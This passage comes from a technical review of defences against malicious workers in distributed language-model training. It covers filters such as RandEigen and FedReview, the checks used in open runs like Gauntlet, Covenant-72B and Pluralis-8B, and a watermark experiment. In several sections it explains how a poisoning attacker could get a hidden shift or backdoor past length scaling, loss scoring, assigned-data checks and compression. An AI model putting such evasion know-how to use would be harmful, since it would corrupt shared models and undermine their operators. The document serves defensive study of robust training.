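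The main tests also did not include A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, min-max or min-sum. Lee and colleagues focused on attacks whose updates are clear outliers, often because they are much larger than honest ones. They say an attack might succeed without biasing any single step by much, but they leave this case, which matters most for small shifts repeated over many rounds, to future work.

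### Watermarks that survive the filter

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) provides some evidence on that case by studying watermarks, which are statistical patterns in machine-generated text that someone with a secret key can detect. A model trained on such text picks up a trace of the pattern, which data owners could use to show that someone trained on their data. The watermark is meant to be harmless, but to the server it looks like a small, steady shift from a few workers.

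Thirty workers fine-tuned the language models Pythia (410 million parameters), Qwen (600 million) and LLaMA (1 billion). Two of the workers, 6.7 percent, used watermarked text. The training data came from either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Based on the experiment's settings, each update the server filtered was the sum of about 40 local steps on Alpaca or 80 on OpenWebText.

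Each p-value in the table is the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the model had never trained on the watermarked text. Huang and colleagues count a watermark as detected if p is below 0.05. In the last column, the watermarking workers shaped their updates to resemble those ordinary text would produce.

| Model and data | Standard watermark, plain average | Standard watermark, RandEigen | Shaped updates, RandEigen |
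|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Pythia, OpenWebText | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.84 | 0.039 |
| Qwen, OpenWebText | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| LLaMA, OpenWebText | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.51 | 0.046 |

RandEigen removed the standard watermark in every case. It also removed two other kinds of watermark that were detectable under plain averaging. But all six models trained with shaped updates still carried a detectable trace.

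Each of these tests was for one worker's watermark, which was in 3.3 percent of the training data. Combining the data of both workers lowered the p-value for Qwen on Alpaca to 5 × 10⁻⁷. With four watermarking workers (13.3 percent), it fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. More workers did not always make detection easier, since Pythia's watermark was undetectable with three of them (p = 0.10).

The trace was much weaker than under a plain average, so RandEigen limited the watermark's influence. Leaving a faint statistical trace also requires far less influence than planting a working backdoor or ruining the model. The study shows that a steady shift can pass the filter and accumulate over 150 or 300 rounds, but it doesn't show that a damaging attack can do the same.

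Huang and colleagues ran RandEigen separately on each layer of Pythia. For a watermark that barely changes the text's statistics, 59 percent of the watermarking workers' layer updates passed the filter when the honest workers also trained on machine-written text, but only 3 percent passed when the honest workers trained on human-written text. RandEigen was apparently reacting mainly to the difference between human and machine writing, so it could also remove an honest worker with unusual data.

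In another test, each worker received a different mix of the two datasets. RandEigen discarded every update in some rounds, so the researchers instead used a version of Multi-Krum that first averages similar updates. The shaped watermark was easiest to detect when the data were most uneven, with a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 0.01 for the most even mix. They attribute this to the wider variation among honest updates, which makes a watermarked update harder to distinguish from them.

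### Runs with a handful of workers

In the idealized case with eight workers, one of them an attacker, checking directions adds nothing to checking distances. When the attacker's update is at the min-max limit of 1.15 spreads, the eight updates vary equally along all seven available directions, so no direction stands out.

The large advantage of strong aggregators also disappears. Seven honest updates can differ along at most six directions, so at least one of these accounts for at least a sixth of the total variance. This makes √V at least 0.41s, however many parameters the model has. A limit based on V instead of s can therefore be tighter by a factor of at most 2.4, not 12,000. Data and Diggavi's error bound for local steps includes the number of parameters divided by the number of workers for a similar reason. A few samples of high-dimensional noise vary far more along some directions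 than the noise does on average.

The usual thresholds are too loose for such small groups, and a simple distance filter would be stricter. If two of ten workers are malicious, they can shift their updates by about 2.0 spreads under a threshold of 4.5 times the honest variance, and by about 2.8 spreads under a threshold of 9 times.

RandEigen's theorem covers a single attacker only when there are at least 12 workers. The method always makes at least one pass, even if there is nothing to remove. If the projections of eight honest updates roughly follow a normal distribution, the first pass discards between three and four of those updates on average. In a DiLoCo round, each discarded update took hundreds of steps to compute.

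Small groups do require less computation. The server can find the exact direction of greatest variance from the inner products between the updates, and eight workers have only 36 of these, including each update's product with itself. For a model the size of BERT, this takes about 400 times fewer multiplications than RandEigen's random projection, and the server doesn't need to split the updates into chunks or compress them. An operator could therefore run the exact check every round, although it would be useful mainly against two or more attackers who push in the same direction.

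### Directional variance after many local steps

If workers have similar data, taking more local steps barely changes how well a directional filter works. Noise grows in proportion to √H along every direction, so the honest variance along each direction stays the same fraction of s². Two malicious workers among ten stand out at 0.85 spreads whether H is 1 or 500. The low similarities measured between DiLoCo updates are consistent with unrelated noise.

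Heterogeneity changes the result because it grows in proportion to H and can concentrate in a few directions. The table uses the earlier example with noise of 10 and heterogeneity of 0.5 per step. It assumes that the eight honest workers form two equal groups pulling in opposite directions, and that two malicious workers again push sideways. The last two columns are measured in spreads.

| H | Spread s | Largest honest standard deviation along one direction | Shift that becomes the largest direction | Min-max limit |
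|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 56.8 | 25.6 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 111.8 | 62.7 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 500 | 335.4 | 263.9 | 1.76 | 1.50 |

After about 57 steps, the disagreement between the two groups adds more variance along its direction than noise adds along any one direction. A full min-max shift still stands out up to H = 100, but only barely. At H = 500 it no longer does, and divide-and-conquer would discard honest workers instead.

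Shuffling the data among the workers would prevent this and keep the threshold at 0.85 spreads, but the spread would still grow with H.

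## What open-internet training runs check before averaging

Three public training runs have accepted updates from strangers, and none is reported to have used a directional filter or any of the other robust rules described so far. They use separate checks to decide whose updates to include, then take a plain average.

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in cryptocurrency, and nobody vetted the participants or their hardware. The researchers call their system of checks Gauntlet.

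*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that again used Gauntlet, this time to train a model of 72 billion parameters. The run was also open to anyone, but each worker needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which the company Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B. Strangers contributed 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The system divides the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and several workers hold copies of each stage. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself.

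| | Gauntlet run | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | 100–200 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| What a worker sends | a compressed gradient, with leftovers from earlier rounds | a compressed accumulated update | 5 percent of its stage's parameters |
| Local steps between exchanges | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Workers in each average | 15 | at most 20, on average 16.9 | about 16 per middle stage |

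Only Covenant-72B used DiLoCo-style updates. Its outer optimizer had no momentum, so each update moved the model once and did not keep moving it in later rounds. In Pluralis-8B, workers average parameters instead of updates. They average a different twentieth of the parameters each time, so each parameter goes 400 steps between averages.

### The checks in each run

In Gauntlet, a computer called the validator decides which updates count:

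1. **Basic checks.** An update must arrive within a short time window and have the right format.
2. **Synchronization.** Each worker sends two values from every block of its model's parameters. From these the validator estimates how many steps the worker's model is from the shared one, and it penalizes a gap of more than three.
3. **Loss score.** The validator applies a worker's update on its own, with a reduced step size, and measures how much the model's loss falls on randomly chosen training text. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run it scored five workers per round.
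4. **Ranking.** Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the workers it has just scored. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
5. **Assigned data.** Every worker has to train on certain text. The validator tests whether the update helps more on that text than on other text, which exposes workers who copy someone else's update or register twice and send the same one.
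6. **Selection and scaling.** The validator picks the workers with the best combined scores. The 1.2-billion-parameter run scaled their updates to equal length and kept only the sign of each parameter's average. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length.

Before a machine could join Pluralis-8B, a service called the Authorizer tested its memory, connection and reachability, required it to log in, and verified that it was running an unmodified copy of the software. New workers then spent 500 steps catching up, during which their parameters had no weight in the average. After that, the system removed workers that repeatedly failed to complete an exchange. The software also shut itself down if it found invalid numbers in its gradients.

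Avraham and colleagues do not describe any comparison of the parameters that different workers send. An attacker who got a modified client past the Authorizer would therefore not need to hide within the spread of honest updates. The average also gives more weight to workers that have processed more examples, and in the published algorithm each worker supplies its own count. A modified client could presumably inflate its count unless the operator checked it against other records.

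An attacker would also have had plenty of spread to hide in, because copies of the same stage differed by slightly more than their average moved between snapshots 500 steps apart. Avraham and colleagues measured this only on Pluralis's own machines, and they expect that contributors' copies differed more.

### Length and loss

Scaling updates by length stops a worker from dominating the average with a huge update, but it barely affects a hidden shift. If the attacker replaces an honest update's random deviation with a sideways shift of the same length, the update's total length stays the same.

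The loss score measures something that distance filters ignore, namely whether an update helps. For a small step β, the score of an update Δ is approximately

β⟨g, Δ⟩ − ½β²q

where g is the gradient and q measures how sharply the loss curves along Δ. The first term depends only on the part of the update that agrees with the gradient. The table gives this term for several updates, as a multiple of an honest worker's. It assumes an honest cosine similarity of 0.1, which makes the spread three times the signal. Lengths are in signals, and the figures are idealized.

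| Update | Length | First term | First term after scaling to honest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest average plus a sideways shift of one spread | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest average shifted straight back by one spread | 2 | −2 | −3.2 |
| Inner-product manipulation, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |

Loss scoring should therefore catch attacks that push against honest progress, including the small reversed updates that defeat Krum. Stretching short updates to full length, as the 1.2-billion-parameter run did, makes these attacks stronger if they pass the check but also easier to spot.

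A sideways shift changes only the second term, the curvature penalty, and the reduced step size makes that term harder to detect. Suppose the first term is 0.010 and the second is 0.002 at full step size. Halving β reduces them to 0.005 and 0.0005, so the penalty drops from 20 percent of the first term to 10 percent. Lidin and colleagues sensibly reduced β because large steps made the rankings inconsistent, but the reduction also hides some of the damage.

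The attacker may score better than honest workers. With AdamW, honest noise is strongest in directions where the loss is very sensitive, so a shift of the same length in flatter directions would raise the loss less. Such a shift does little immediate harm, but an attacker can repeat it for thousands of rounds.

Backdoors are harder still to catch this way, because the validator's text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

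### Rankings and assigned data

A long-term ranking makes loss scoring more sensitive, because a worker whose updates are always slightly worse than everyone else's will sink even if no single score is conclusive. But a shift that doesn't worsen the worker's score in any round won't lower its ranking, even over 20,000 rounds. OpenSkill summarizes how useful a worker's updates have been but not their direction, so it cannot replace the running sums of deviations discussed earlier.

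Workers can also improve their ranking by processing more data. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a worker that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000. An attacker with extra hardware could do the same to make up for the ranking it loses by submitting a harmful shift. It could also attack only occasionally. If the validator scores five of at least 15 workers at random, a bad update has at least a two-thirds chance of not being scored in its own round.

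The assigned-data check is more of an obstacle to A Little Is Enough. Its malicious workers all send the same vector, which has no special connection to any one worker's assigned text, so the check should score it near zero. An honest update passes because it contains traces of the particular examples the worker trained on, and those traces are part of the spread among honest updates.

The attacker can get around this by doing the assigned training and adding its shift to the result. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding a shift of one spread lengthens the update from 3.2 signals to 4.4. Scaling it back to the honest length keeps 73 percent of the shift. Averaged over 17 workers, the remaining shift moves the model sideways by about 13 percent of the honest progress in that round. Scaling also shrinks the update's useful part to 73 percent, which would probably lower the worker's rank if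 the validator scores the update after scaling. A smaller shift or more training data would reduce that risk. These figures are idealized and ignore compression.

### Peer review by loss

The *FedReview* defence, whose min-max test appeared earlier, gives the job of measuring loss to other workers. In each round, the server sends all the updates to reviewers who did not submit one themselves. Each reviewer then:

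1. adds each update to the shared model and measures the loss on its own training data;
2. finds the median loss and the median distance of the losses from it;
3. counts the updates whose loss exceeds the median by more than that distance;
4. ranks all the updates from worst to best.

The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts, removes that many updates by majority vote, and averages the rest.

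Zheng and colleagues tested this with 20 percent of workers malicious. Each malicious worker sent the honest average reversed and multiplied by five, and malicious reviewers also submitted false rankings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Best other defence tested | FedReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 85.5 | 0.4 | 52.1 | 83.0 |
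| EMNIST | 81.1 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 66.2 | 84.6 |
| FEMNIST | 62.5 | 3.4 | 51.4 | 56.5 |

This is strong evidence that loss scoring works against updates that reverse training. But such updates raise the loss immediately, so the test is only weak evidence about sideways shifts. Zheng and colleagues report that FedReview also limited an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, but that attack too aimed to lower overall accuracy.

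The threshold is strict. By definition, half of the losses lie further from the median than the median distance, so if the losses are symmetrical, a quarter of the updates exceed the threshold even when every worker is honest. With ten updates, FedReview would discard two or three. In the tests without attackers, its accuracy still matched that of plain averaging.

FedReview would be awkward to use in a DiLoCo run with eight workers, because all eight submit updates and nobody is left to review them. Reviewers would also have to download every update, which takes a lot of bandwidth for a large model. Gauntlet avoids both problems by using a validator, but everyone then has to trust the validator.

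### What compression does to the spread

Both Gauntlet runs compress updates before sending them. The 1.2-billion-parameter run used DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimizer:

1. The worker adds its new gradient to a stored total of what it has not yet sent, after shrinking that total slightly.
2. It divides the total into blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
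3. It sends only the strongest waves and subtracts them from the stored total.

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which applies the same idea to accumulated updates but selects parameters directly, without the waves. In each block of 4,096 values, the worker sends the 64 largest, rounding each to one of four levels, which takes two bits. Each value's position takes another 12 bits. A block therefore needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The worker multiplies what it didn't send by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's update.

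The stored leftovers act like the worker momentum described earlier. If a worker sent nothing for a long time, steady progress would grow to 20 times its one-round size, while independent noise would grow to only 3.2 times its one-round size. Before compression, this could lower the spread-to-signal ratio by a factor of up to about six.

Selecting a few values, by contrast, increases the spread that a server can measure. If two honest workers chose their 64 positions independently, they would share only one on average. Their compressed updates would be almost at right angles, even if their full updates were fairly similar. Real workers probably overlap more, because some parameters have large shared changes. *Covenant-72B* does not report how similar the compressed updates were.

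Compression also breaks the median and the trimmed mean in their usual forms. When 17 workers independently choose which values to send, the server receives an average of only 0.27 values per parameter. If it treats missing values as zero, the median is almost always zero and training stalls, while the trimmed mean discards any value that only one worker sends. An operator would need a rule designed for sparse updates or would have to collect the full updates.

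An attacker also has to adapt, because each worker can send only 1.6 percent of its values and has to round them. Adding a fifth of a standard deviation to every parameter, as in the backdoor tests of Baruch and colleagues, would mostly disappear under these limits. But the attacker can choose which values to send. If it picks the same positions every round and honest workers' choices are independent, then in about 78 percent of rounds, none of 16 honest workers sends a value for a given one of those positions. In those rounds, the attacker's value sets the direction in which that parameter moves.

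Researchers have begun to test hidden attacks when updates are compressed. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, for example, malicious workers choose random positions at each step and apply A Little Is Enough or inner-product manipulation only at those positions.

### How many workers an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate the realistic share of malicious phones at about 0.01 percent because controlling more would be difficult and expensive. Papers often assume that 20 to 50 percent of participants are malicious. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at roughly $25 each and break their security, rent a network of hacked ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then need engineers to keep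 the malicious code working as the app changed, and could make more money by using that much access for bank fraud.

They consider 0.1 percent realistic for attackers who can only alter training data. They also found that limiting the length of updates protected these systems as well as more complicated rules did, which supports the scaling used in the Gauntlet runs.

These percentages do not carry over to small open runs. A single attacker accounts for 6.7 percent of the average in the 1.2-billion-parameter run and at least 5 percent in Covenant-72B. The attacker can join with its own device, so it doesn't have to break into anyone else's. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already stops people from creating large numbers of fake participants, whereas Gauntlet has to be designed to handle repeated registration.

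To fill four of Covenant-72B's 20 places, an attacker would still need at least 32 B200 chips and would have to outrank other workers. But Gauntlet pays for useful updates, so an attacker whose updates scored well would recover some of the cost.

Pluralis-8B required much cheaper hardware but allowed only about 60 contributors at a time. Contributors held roughly three quarters of the places in each middle stage. The Authorizer assigned each machine to a stage, so an attacker who wanted four of the 16 places in one stage would need about 20 machines, a third of the contributors allowed at a time, if the machines were spread evenly over the five middle stages. In total, 176 operators provided the 330 machines, and many applicants never got in.

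A 20 percent share therefore seems high for an ordinary participant in these runs, but possible for a well-funded one. A lone attacker with 5 or 6 percent is more realistic, and a plain average dilutes that attacker's shift by a factor of 15 to 20.

### What the runs tested

The reports on the three runs describe no attack that hid within the spread of honest updates, and no test of one. For the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues simulated one worker with extra data and another whose model had fallen three rounds behind. They report that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious workers, but give no figures. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can get through before a worker's score falls.

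In the Covenant-72B run, a mean of 24.4 workers submitted updates each round, and a mean of 16.9 had their updates averaged. Some of the others failed checks or sent poor updates, but some were left out because each round had only 20 places, so the difference is not a count of attackers.

Avraham and colleagues tested slow connections, sudden departures and failed exchanges. *Agora* does not list *SENTINEL* among the run's checks. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested that Pluralis defence against a relative of A Little Is Enough, but it examines intermediate results, not the parameters that workers average within a stage.

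The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85. Pluralis had a better comparison than most operators because it could compare its public run with a run of the same model design on a dedicated cluster. The cluster run had slightly lower loss, which Avraham and colleagues attribute to uneven hardware, incomplete averaging and workers coming and going in the public run. A mild attack could produce a similar gap. The cluster run also ended after 27,000 steps, less than half of the public run's 60,000.
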